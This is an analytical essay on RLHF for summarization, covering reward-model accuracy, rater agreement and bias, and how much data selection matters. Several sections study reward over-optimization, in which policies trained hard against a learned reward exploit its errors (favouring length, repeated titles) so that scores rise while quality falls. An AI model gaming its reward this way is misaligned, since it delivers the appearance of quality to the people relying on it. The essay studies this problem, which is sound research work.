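The larger policy also wrote good summaries of CNN/DM news articles without further training. Raters gave them an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the reference summaries. In its post, OpenAI says the policy's summaries rate higher than the references after controlling for length. That claim rests partly on extrapolation, because the policy's summaries averaged 175 characters and the references 314. The policy had learned to write summaries of at most 48 tokens, so it is unclear whether it would have used the extra space well.

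### What the reward model learned

On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, the larger reward model matched the researchers' own choices 78% of the time, the same as a single rater. The majority choice of three or more raters matched them 84% of the time.

News summaries were a harder test because none of the training comparisons involved news. The larger reward model matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time, almost the same as the 66.9% agreement between raters, but only about 4 points more often than always picking the longer summary, which would have matched them 62.4% of the time. (The main text also gives 62.4% for the smaller reward model, but the appendix gives 64.8%, so the main text may have repeated the length figure by mistake.) The larger reward model matched the majority choice of raters, which is less noisy than individual choices, 80% of the time, compared with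 57.5% for the length rule. The standard errors are 6 to 8 points, so this is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the reward model had learned more than length.

The researchers also altered summaries in ways that should make them worse. When they swapped people's roles, so that the wrong person did something, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It was much less reliable when they repeated a post's title twice, scoring the repeated version above the single title 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

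The larger reward model's weakness on improvements that shorten a summary is clearer next to its results on those that lengthen one. The raters who chose between the two versions hadn't made the edit and didn't know which version was the edited one. The appendix gives these results:

| Effect of the edit on length | Raters chose the edited version | Reward model scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |
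| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 83.7% |

The figures given earlier for shortening edits, 76.4% and 62.6%, come from the main text. The averages imply that only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, which is why the overall result looks so good. Raters were 12 points less likely to choose an improvement that shortened the summary than one that didn't. For the reward model the difference was 23 points, so it roughly doubled the raters' tendency.

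### Random error and shared bias

A single rater agreed with a researcher 72% of the time on training comparisons that several people had judged, and the majority choice of three raters did so 77% of the time. The following calculation, which isn't in the paper, tests whether random mistakes could explain that improvement.

Suppose every comparison has a right answer and is equally hard, and that each rater or researcher gets it right with probability q, independently of everyone else. Two people agree when they are both right or both wrong, so the 72% agreement rate means that

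q² + (1 − q)² = 0.72, which gives q ≈ 0.83.

A majority of three is right if all three raters are right or exactly two are:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.92.

The majority should then agree with a researcher with probability

0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.78.

The observed figure was 77%, so random error fits well. The assumption that all comparisons are equally difficult can't be exactly true, but the improvement from adding raters rules out some alternatives. If 44% of comparisons were so easy that everyone chose the same summary, and people chose at random on the rest, they would still agree 72% of the time. But adding raters wouldn't improve agreement with a researcher, because a majority vote can't predict a random choice.

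The calculation fits less well for summaries from the 1.3B supervised model. Raters agreed with each other on 69% of these comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. These rates imply that raters were right 80% of the time and researchers 84%, so a rater and a researcher should have agreed 71% of the time, but they agreed 78% of the time. The gap is about two and a half standard errors, allowing for sampling error in all three rates. It might be chance, or the three rates might come from somewhat different comparisons.

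A more serious limitation is that "right" in this calculation only means the answer people tend to give. Suppose that everyone, including the researchers, leans towards the worse summary on a fifth of comparisons, perhaps because it is longer. On those comparisons each person picks the better summary only 17% of the time, and on the others they still pick it 83% of the time. The agreement rates don't change, but the accuracy does:

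| | No shared bias | Shared bias on a fifth of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 72% | 72% |
| Majority of three agrees with a researcher | 78% | 78% |
| One rater picks the better summary | 83% | 70% |
| Majority of three picks the better summary | 92% | 75% |
| Very large majority vote picks the better summary | nearly 100% | 80% |

The researchers could measure only the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. Adding raters or training on more comparisons reduces random error but leaves the bias in place.

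Stiennon and colleagues' procedure might even have strengthened a bias that raters and researchers shared. The researchers trained raters to apply the researchers' standard and kept those who did, so if the researchers overvalued some feature of a summary, the remaining raters probably did too. In 2019, low agreement between raters and researchers was at least a sign that something was wrong. After training, high agreement could mean that raters had become more careful or that they had adopted the researchers' biases.

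The failed attempts to filter the data don't settle this either. The researchers judged each filter by how well the resulting reward model predicted raters' choices. A filter that removed a shared bias would have looked worse on that test, because the validation answers contained the same bias. Detecting such a bias would take a check that doesn't depend on the raters' preferences, such as testing whether someone who has read only the summary can answer questions about the post.

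### How researchers use the comparisons now

Researchers still train and test models on this dataset. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) optimized a 2.8B policy against a reward model trained on TL;DR and used GPT-4 to compare the policy's summaries with the references. The resulting win rates aren't directly comparable with the 2020 results, since GPT-4 may weigh length and accuracy differently from the human raters.

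Each comparison comes with an anonymous rater ID, so other recent work uses the data to study differences between raters. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025), a paper on fitting summaries to individual readers, lists 76 raters and 81 sources of summaries. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) group raters with similar preferences, train a reward model for each group, and report that this improved win rates. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) adapts a shared reward model to each rater and tests it on 50 of that rater's comparisons.

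The dataset is an awkward choice for training personalized reward models. OpenAI's researchers had trained the labelers towards a single standard and dismissed some who didn't meet it, so the remaining differences between labelers probably understate how much ordinary readers disagree. Some of those differences may also reflect how carefully each labeler worked, and a personalized reward model could learn them as if they were differences in taste.

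## What happens when a summary reward is optimized hard

The larger final policy in the 2020 study had a KL divergence of 14 nats from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies that diverged much further, to find out how hard they could optimize before the reward model's scores became useless. They used an earlier version of the reward model, changed the KL penalty to vary the amount of optimization, and had raters compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

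Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. Heavier optimization led to over-optimization, in which raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted. Eventually the predictions became anti-correlated with raters' choices, so raters tended to prefer summaries from policies with lower predicted scores.

The paper includes samples from a policy 250 nats from its starting point. In a forty-token summary, that shift makes each token about 500 times as probable, on average, as it was under the starting model, compared with 1.4 times for the final policy. The paper describes the samples as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but still conveying the rough gist of the post. They would probably have passed a check that only tested whether summaries were on topic.

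### Why the score and the quality come apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss a simple model in which a summary's score is its true quality plus an independent error. If both were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a reward model that scored summaries this way would pick the better of two random summaries 75% of the time, about as accurate as the 2020 reward models.

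If we draw 64 summaries and keep the one with the highest score, its score is on average 3.3 above the mean, but its quality is only 1.7 above. The rest is error, because a summary is most likely to score highest if it is good and the reward model also overrates it. Reinforcement learning has much the same effect, because it makes high-scoring summaries more probable whether the score reflects quality or error.

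This explains why optimized summaries fall short of their scores, but not why they get worse. With 2,048 draws instead of 64, the average error and the average quality in the example both rise to 2.4. For quality to fall, the reward model has to make larger mistakes on the summaries the policy is moving towards. That is plausible because the reward model learned from a limited number of comparisons covering a fairly narrow range of summaries. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contains only cases where longer answers are better. It will keep rewarding length after extra text stops helping.

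The final 2020 policy doesn't seem to have reached that stage. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often various predictors matched a rater's choice between two summaries from the same 6.7B model:

| Predictor | Both summaries from the supervised model | Both summaries from the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% |
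| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

The larger reward model's agreement with raters fell by about 7 points, while raters' agreement with each other fell by about 10. The second drop is uncertain (standard error about 6 points), but it suggests that two summaries from the better policy are harder to tell apart. The reward model still predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater could, but ROUGE had become no better than chance.

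### Best-of-N and the comparison with ROUGE

Best-of-N is a convenient way to compare different rewards, because it needs no training run and uses only how a reward ranks the candidates. It also has a known KL divergence from the starting model. Let u be the share of the model's own output that a summary outscores. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N × u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 draws must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density. Since log u averages −1/N for the winning summary,

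KL = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Assuming no ties, the divergence for best-of-N with N = 64 is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. With N = 2,048, the largest value Stiennon and colleagues tried, it is 6.6 nats. Each doubling of N adds only about 0.7 nats, so reaching 14 nats would take around 3.3 million samples per post.

The researchers drew samples from the 1.3B supervised model and selected the best according to ROUGE or one of three reward models. Summary quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, including an earlier version trained on about three quarters as much data. Over-optimization can therefore occur with a fixed formula as well as with a learned reward.

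Distance from the supervised model, measured in nats, is not a reliable way to compare how much different methods exploit the reward model. At the same average reward, raters judged summaries from best-of-N and reinforcement learning to be about equally good, but the reinforcement learning policy had moved further from the supervised model. A policy at 14 nats has therefore not necessarily exploited the reward model more than a best-of-N sampler at 6 nats.

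### Replacing the raters with a "gold" model

Plotting these curves in detail takes a great many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. The experiment tested general instruction-following rather than summarization, using prompts from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained a language model to follow instructions.

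The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how quickly the score rises at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimization lowers it. For best-of-N, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000 and found that it still held up to N = 60,000, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen.

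Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could optimize against them for longer. A 6B policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2B one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Contrary to what its usual justification suggests, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, which stopping early would also have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

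The same curve appears in policies trained by DPO and other *direct alignment* methods, even though these have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes how these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, change with distance from the starting model.

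### How much do more comparisons help?

Training the proxies on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, while collecting four times as many helped substantially. Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple rule linking α and β to the amount of data.

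*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a theory in which the achievable gain is roughly the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization gains nothing more from the data and risks exploiting errors in the proxy reward.

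The test of how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, used a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of chat responses. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment can't really distinguish the two. It does rule out faster growth, since the square root of M explained only 80.3%. The pattern also held when noise made about a third of the labels contradict the gold score.

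Either version implies steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, doubling the comparisons from 32,000 to 64,000 would raise it by about 3%. But Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Their smallest dataset covered only two prompts, so some of the benefit they attribute to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts.

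The theory, applied loosely to the 2020 study, suggests a limit on divergence of around 11 nats, the logarithm of the study's 64,832 comparisons. The final policy's 14 nats is of the same order, and 250 nats is far above it. I wouldn't read much into the match, because the theory leaves out constants that matter here and reinforcement learning uses up divergence faster than best-of-N.

No human raters took part in either set of experiments, which is a more basic limitation. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the curves don't measure any gap between what raters choose and what they want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If raters overvalue length, a gold model trained on their choices will score long summaries too highly, and its score could keep rising while summaries get worse for readers. The 2020 curves have a similar limitation because they measure quality by raters'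 choices.

### Errors that optimization magnifies or creates

Optimization doesn't change the reward model, so in a sense all of its errors were there from the start. In practice, it matters whether they affect summaries that the starting model already writes, because developers can measure those errors on ordinary held-out comparisons, and optimization only magnifies them. Those comparisons will miss errors that affect only summaries the starting model would almost never write, and these bad summaries appear only as a result of optimization.

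Optimization magnifies the 2020 reward model's excessive preference for length. It also magnified the copying in 2019, since the untrained model already copied the occasional sentence. The 2020 reward model's overrating of a post's title repeated twice is closer to an error that optimization creates. A supervised summarizer presumably writes the title twice very rarely, so the overrating would do little harm until optimization led a policy to produce such summaries. The researchers discovered the problem before that happened because they built such summaries by hand, which suggests that developers can catch some of these errors before training.

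Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction in their formulas. They attribute the proxy's steady overestimate to noise in its scores, which affects α. They attribute the eventual fall in quality, which β describes, mainly to the policy leaving the range of text that the proxy learned from. Collecting new comparisons partway through training should reduce the fall but not the steady overestimate. By their formula, splitting a run that would have ended at its peak into two rounds, with a new reward model for the second, raises the gold score by 69%. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in each round.

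If a reward model exaggerates raters' preference for length, showing the raters some long, bad summaries should correct the exaggeration, but any bias the raters share will remain.

Penalizing length directly is another option. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't eliminate over-optimization, and may have made it worse. That makes sense if length is only one of many features a policy can exploit, because penalizing it leaves the others available. The paper also reports that smaller models, and models with less room to move from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

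### What reward models pick up besides quality

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure which features a reward model rewards. They compared two versions of a small open-source model. The earlier version had learned from three datasets, including OpenAI's summary comparisons. The later version had also learned from 160,800 comparisons of chatbot dialogues, collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each dialogue for those two target features and for 17 "spoiler" features, such as eloquence, that the reward model might learn by accident.

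With other features held equal, the earlier version of the reward model scored eloquent text 1.40 points higher than other text, and the later version scored it 0.81 points higher. The reward for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. The new comparisons thus taught the model to reward harmlessness, as intended, and weakened its unintended preference for eloquence without removing it. Agreement with the human choices in the dialogue data rose from 57% to 74%, although 8% of pairs went from right to wrong.

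The reward model may not be at fault for all of the remaining 26%. On pairs that both versions got wrong, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs that both got right. Some of the human labels may have been doubtful, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share a bias. Either way, how often a reward model disagrees with its raters doesn't directly measure the errors that a policy could exploit.

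Some of what a reward model learns is specific to how researchers collected the data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same 1B reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a chat dataset, then repeated this for a second dataset. Each comparison was in 20 of the 25 subsets. They measured memorization by how much more confidently the model predicted the human choice when that comparison was in its training data than when it wasn't.

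In one dataset, with responses from 21 chatbots, the reward model's behavior depended most on which chatbot had written each response. The reward model had learned to recognize the chatbots people usually preferred, and it memorized many of the cases where people chose differently. In the other dataset, one model wrote all the responses, so the reward model couldn't use this shortcut. There, it did worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the reward model had memorized traits of that group.

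A reward model trained on the OpenAI summary data could learn a similar shortcut, recognizing which summary a person wrote, because many of the comparisons pair a human reference with a machine-written summary. This would help much less during reinforcement learning, when a machine writes every summary. It is unknown whether the 2020 reward models used this shortcut.

The findings on length are more relevant to optimization. The reward models applied a preference for longer, more complex responses to comparisons they hadn't seen, and they memorized the exceptions. In the dataset with many chatbots, the most heavily memorized examples included some where people had chosen a very short response, sometimes a single word. A policy in training keeps writing new text, which the reward model scores using its general preference for length and complexity. The memorized exceptions don't correct that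 preference on new text, even though they make the reward model look accurate on its training data.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained no policies and found only associations between features and behavior, so their results don't show that this mechanism causes long outputs. They cite earlier studies, including work by Singhal and colleagues, in which replacing the reward model with a simple measure of surface features often reduced performance only slightly. A large part of the gain from a learned reward may therefore come from surface features too, though how much probably depends on the task. In the 2020 study, length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7B policy and its supervised counterpart.

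### Do optimized summaries lose their emotion?

The two summaries of the wedding post differ in tone as well as coverage. One mentions "doubts", while the other describes the writer turning into a "blubbering baby". Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) claim in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* that RLHF pushes summaries towards the first, more neutral tone. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on TL;DR and CNN/DM, scored the summaries with automatic sentiment classifiers, and measured how much the scores varied. They take low variance, which means the summaries are more alike in tone, as a sign of neutrality.

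They report that RLHF cut this variance by 30–40% compared with the supervised model. Their own results give a much wider range, depending on the strength of the KL penalty:

| Training | Sentiment variance | Change from supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.210 | n/a |
| RLHF, β = 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| RLHF, β = 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| RLHF, β = 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |

A stronger KL penalty should keep the policy closer to the supervised model, and so keep the variance closer to 0.210. Instead, the variance moves further from 0.210 as the penalty increases. If over-optimization were removing the emotion, the policy trained with the weakest penalty should have lost the most.

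The penalty for departing from the supervised model cannot by itself explain why the policy becomes more neutral than that model. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the change to the penalty, which they say suppresses emotional words. But if every summary earned the same reward, the supervised model would best satisfy the training objective, however strong the penalty. Something in the reward or the training runs must therefore be involved.

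They also say that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative influence on emotional words. The table behind this claim splits the influence of each part of the training objective into positive and negative shares that add up to 100%. So 82% of the penalty's influence was negative, compared with 58% of the reward model's and 75% of the influence from PPO's limit on the size of each update. These figures don't establish which of the three contributed most to the negative influence.

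The human evidence is more straightforward, but it comes from only three annotators judging 50 pairs of summaries. They found the RLHF summaries more neutral, with an average rating of 2.1 against 3.4 for the supervised model's, and agreed reasonably well (kappa = 0.62). This makes some loss of emotion plausible, though the cause remains unclear.

It is also unclear whether the loss is an error. The annotators rated how neutral the summaries sounded, and the paper doesn't report which ones people preferred. A reader might well want a plain account of a news story, but the wedding post is mostly about the writer's dread of breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law.

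## Choosing training comparisons by how much raters agree

Most of the 2020 summary comparisons have only one rater's answer, but some have many. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) used these repeated judgments to study how agreement among raters affects what a reward model learns.

Two example pairs of summaries show how much rater agreement can vary. The first pair summarizes a post about a road trip across the US. One summary asks whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, and the other also asks for the best route. Each got 11 votes. The second pair summarizes a post by someone dating a married man. One summary explains that he is separated but still lives with his wife, and that the writer's friends don't approve. The other contains the confusing sentence "This is not what friends see when they look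 at me." All 22 votes went to the clear summary.

The same raters could agree less on the road-trip summaries, which are about equally good, than on the dating summaries, one of which is plainly worse. Gooding and Mansoor call the gap in quality between two summaries the "quality differential" and argue that it strongly influences agreement. The 2020 study supports them. Its researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same reinforcement learning policy, and about 80% of the time when one came from a supervised model and the other was the human reference. A project could therefore raise its agreement rate just by showing raters easier pairs.

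Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) formalize this idea in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Suppose each summary has a true reward, each rater perceives it with some personal bias, and the rater picks whichever summary seems better. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability of choosing A is σ(r_A − r_B), which is the Bradley–Terry model. As the gap in reward widens, fewer raters have biases large enough to make them choose the worse summary.

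This derivation assumes that raters' biases vary equally on every pair. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that drops the assumption and gives each output its own spread of opinion, s:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reward gap of 1 with a combined spread of 4 produces a 60–40 split, and so does a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1. Votes alone can't distinguish two similar summaries from two quite different ones that divide readers, so low agreement is only a rough guide to the quality differential.

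### Four sets of 2,000 comparisons

Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, using only comparisons that more than one person had judged. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a balanced spread of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. For the highest- and lowest-agreement sets, they also favored comparisons with many votes. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set, using Google's T5 language model, and tested the models on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons.

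The model trained on the spread set improved fastest and reached the highest accuracy. The low-agreement model learned slowly and ended with much lower accuracy than the other three. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a reward model benefits from training on both easy and difficult examples.

They then compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of CNN/DM news articles. The experts rated coherence (whether the summary is well organized), consistency (whether its facts match the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (whether it selects the important content). The table gives Kendall rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

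| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-2, for comparison | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.75 means the reward model and the experts order 87.5% of pairs the same way. At 0.35, the figure is 67.5%.

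The reward model that best predicted raters' choices measured factual consistency poorly, worse than ROUGE-2, which only counts shared word pairs. The high-agreement model measured consistency well but relevance less well. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that the choice of comparisons changes which aspects of quality a reward model learns, and that developers might choose comparisons to target particular aspects. A plausible explanation is that raters agree most readily about blatant errors and are more divided about which details matter.

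### Did agreement cause the difference?

The random set casts doubt on this conclusion. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that its distribution of agreement is close to the spread set's, because relatively few comparisons had repeated judgments to choose from. But the models trained on these two sets have correlations with consistency of 0.69 and 0.35. If two sets with similar agreement can differ by 0.34, the 0.40 difference between the high-agreement and spread sets may have little to do with agreement. It could come from which comparisons were in each set, or from chance in training, since only one reward model was trained on each set.

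The random set also has the highest average across the four qualities, at 0.63, compared with 0.57 for both the high-agreement and spread sets. Choosing comparisons without regard to agreement would therefore have been the best way to train a generally good reward model for summaries.

The correlations are also imprecise. They appear to compare rankings of whole summarization systems, and SummEval's experts rated only about 16. With so few systems, correlations between unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. The differences between the trained models on coherence and relevance could easily be noise, and even the gap in consistency is weaker evidence than it looks. The reward models had also learned from Reddit posts, so the test measures how well their preferences carry over to news.

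The accuracy result comes from a test labeled by the same raters who labeled the training data, as in the OpenAI studies, so it can't reveal biases those raters share. A randomly chosen test set also mixes easy and hard pairs, much like the spread and random training sets, which gives those two an advantage over sets made up of extremes.

Finally, Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a small summarizer and graded the summaries with ROUGE. The spread set produced the highest scores before overfitting began, the low-agreement set produced the lowest, and the high-agreement set did not improve two of the three ROUGE measures. But ROUGE had failed to predict raters' choices between summaries from the final 2020 policy. Human raters didn't evaluate the trained summarizers, so it is unknown whether people would prefer the summaries that the spread set led to.

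The low-agreement set's poor performance is the most reliable result, because it appears in all three tests. It is also the least surprising. When raters split 11–11, neither summary is the right answer, so any label that picks one is arbitrary. Gooding and Mansoor don't explain how they labeled such ties. A set of the most contested pairs would contain many labels close to random, and 2,000 comparisons may be too few for the errors to average out.

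### How informative is a close vote?

Statistics offers a reason to expect that moderately clear pairs are the most useful. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. In a simplified case where the reward depends on a single feature of a summary, the information that one vote provides about that feature's weight is proportional to

d² × p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of choosing A and d = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the reward difference. The second factor is largest for even splits, because their outcomes are hardest to predict. The first is zero for even splits, because two summaries that don't differ in the feature reveal nothing about its weight. Multiplying them gives:

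| Expected split | Reward difference | Relative information per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60–40 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 75–25 | 1.10 | 0.23 |
| 92–8 | 2.44 | 0.44 |
| 99–1 | 4.60 | 0.21 |
| 99.9–0.1 | 6.91 | 0.05 |

Pairs are most useful when raters split about 92–8, where two raters would agree about 85% of the time. Clearer pairs are still useful, but nearly even ones are almost worthless, which would explain why the low-agreement set did so much worse than the high-agreement one. Real summaries differ in many features at once, though, so close votes can also be useful. The one on the wedding pair, for example, helps show how raters weigh coverage against accuracy.

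*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) tested selection rules based on this idea. The best rules chose batches of comparisons that maximized the total Fisher information across many features, which favors moderate reward differences and pairs that differ in varied ways. These rules gave better and more stable results than choosing the pairs with the closest or most distant predicted scores. This supports using a mixture rather than either extreme. However, an existing reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't account for careless human raters, and the responses came from chatbots rather than summarizers.

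Shen and colleagues use the current reward model's scores to predict which pairs will be informative, before any raters vote. This also avoids the expense of selecting by agreement, which requires paying several raters to judge each pair. Three votes on each of 2,000 pairs cost as much as one vote on each of 6,000. If the 2020 study's gain of 1.1 percentage points per doubling applied at this scale, the larger set would add about 1.7 points of accuracy, and selecting by agreement would have to add more than that to be a better use of the money.

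### Does dropping contested comparisons help?

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train their models, notes that a 2022 chatbot project excluded comparisons where the rater chose the weakest available level of preference. The summarization researchers had found in 2020 that similar filtering generally didn't help.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a chatbot for social conversation, contains a more direct test. Three annotators judged each pair of responses, and the developers trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the unanimous pairs, every annotator's answer including the conflicting ones, or one randomly chosen answer per pair. They tested each model both on single answers and on unanimous pairs. The following accuracies are for models that score each response separately:

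| Training data | Tested on single answers | Tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of these comparisons | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All answers | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random answer per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Dropping contested pairs made no real difference. This contradicts the strong version of Gooding and Mansoor's claim, that the mix of agreement has a large effect on accuracy, but it fits their finding that a random sample does well. The tests differ because the filtered set was presumably smaller, whereas Gooding and Mansoor kept the size constant. If so, each unanimous pair was more useful on average, but not by enough to justify collecting three answers and discarding the contested pairs.

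The choice of test data mattered more. Training raised accuracy by about 4 points on unanimous pairs but seemed to achieve almost nothing on single answers. No model can predict a label that depends on which annotator happened to answer, so contested test pairs make any improvement look smaller. Gooding and Mansoor's test set was a random sample and probably had the same problem, which would have made their reward models look more alike than they were. However, testing only on unanimous pairs leaves out the judgments that are hardest to get right.

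People don't always repeat even their strong preferences. In a check for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices three days later and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. The paper then tested only on pairs that participants had marked "much better". The check covered only 75 comparisons, so the difference in repeat rates could be due to chance.

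CharacterFlywheel cautions that it measured engagement, which is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Gooding and Mansoor's high-agreement model correlated highly with factual consistency, which is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

Filtering looks more useful when the labels come from a weak model. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 125-million-parameter model labeled pairs of chatbot responses for training a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Training on only the 30% of labels in which the smaller model was most confident gave an average score of 70.0 from a gold reward model, compared with 66.7 for all its labels and 65.7 for human labels. A model that small probably mislabels many close pairs, so dropping those pairs removes many errors. The experiment didn't include a set with a spread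 of confidence levels, so it doesn't show that clear pairs alone are better than a mixture.

Gooding and Mansoor had suggested labeling easy pairs automatically and reserving people's time for difficult ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a much larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. In the first stage, people carefully verified a set of comparisons, using search engines to check facts. The researchers then looked for new pairs resembling those that their reward model predicted wrongly or with low confidence, and had language models label them using the human-verified examples as a guide. In the second stage, they automatically kept existing comparisons when their reward model's prediction matched the label with high confidence. They trained their final models on 26 million of the original 40 million pairs. The automatic stage takes little human work, but it could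 preserve a bias that the reward model shares with the original labels, such as a preference for longer responses.

### Using the size of the majority

Developers who already have several votes per pair can keep the contested pairs and tell the reward model which ones they are. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, do this by ranking comparisons according to how strongly raters agreed. Suppose raters split 4–0 on one pair and 3–1 on another, and the reward model gives the preferred responses leads of s₁ and s₂. Training maximizes

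[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] × [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)].

This pushes both leads above zero and makes the unanimous pair's lead the larger of the two. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot responses with four judgments per pair. Averaged over 30 training runs, it scored 3.0 percentage points higher than ordinary training on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and matched ordinary training's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. When they ranked comparisons by whether each rater had called the preference "clear" or "slight", the gain was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant. Agreement between raters therefore seems to measure the strength of a preference better than raters' own descriptions of it. But each pair needed four judgments, so the experiment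 doesn't show that repeated votes are a better use of money than new pairs.

A simpler method is to train on vote shares instead of majority labels, which are the same for a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split. Fang and colleagues compared the two methods and found that neither was consistently more accurate. When they trained on MultiPref, majority labels did better on the original RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but worse on a benchmark of human preferences (57.1% against 59.3%). When they trained on HelpSteer3, vote shares did slightly better on both.

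The difference was clearer when Fang and colleagues trained policies with PPO against reward models fitted to MultiPref and measured quality with a separate gold reward model. Quality fell quickly with the reward model trained on majority labels but not with the one trained on vote shares. They attribute the fall to the policy exploiting the reward model's errors. Yet the two reward models had performed about equally well when used only to pick the best of several responses. The gap probably appeared under PPO because majority labels exaggerate the reward differences on contested pairs, and sustained optimization gives a policy more opportunity to exploit the exaggeration.

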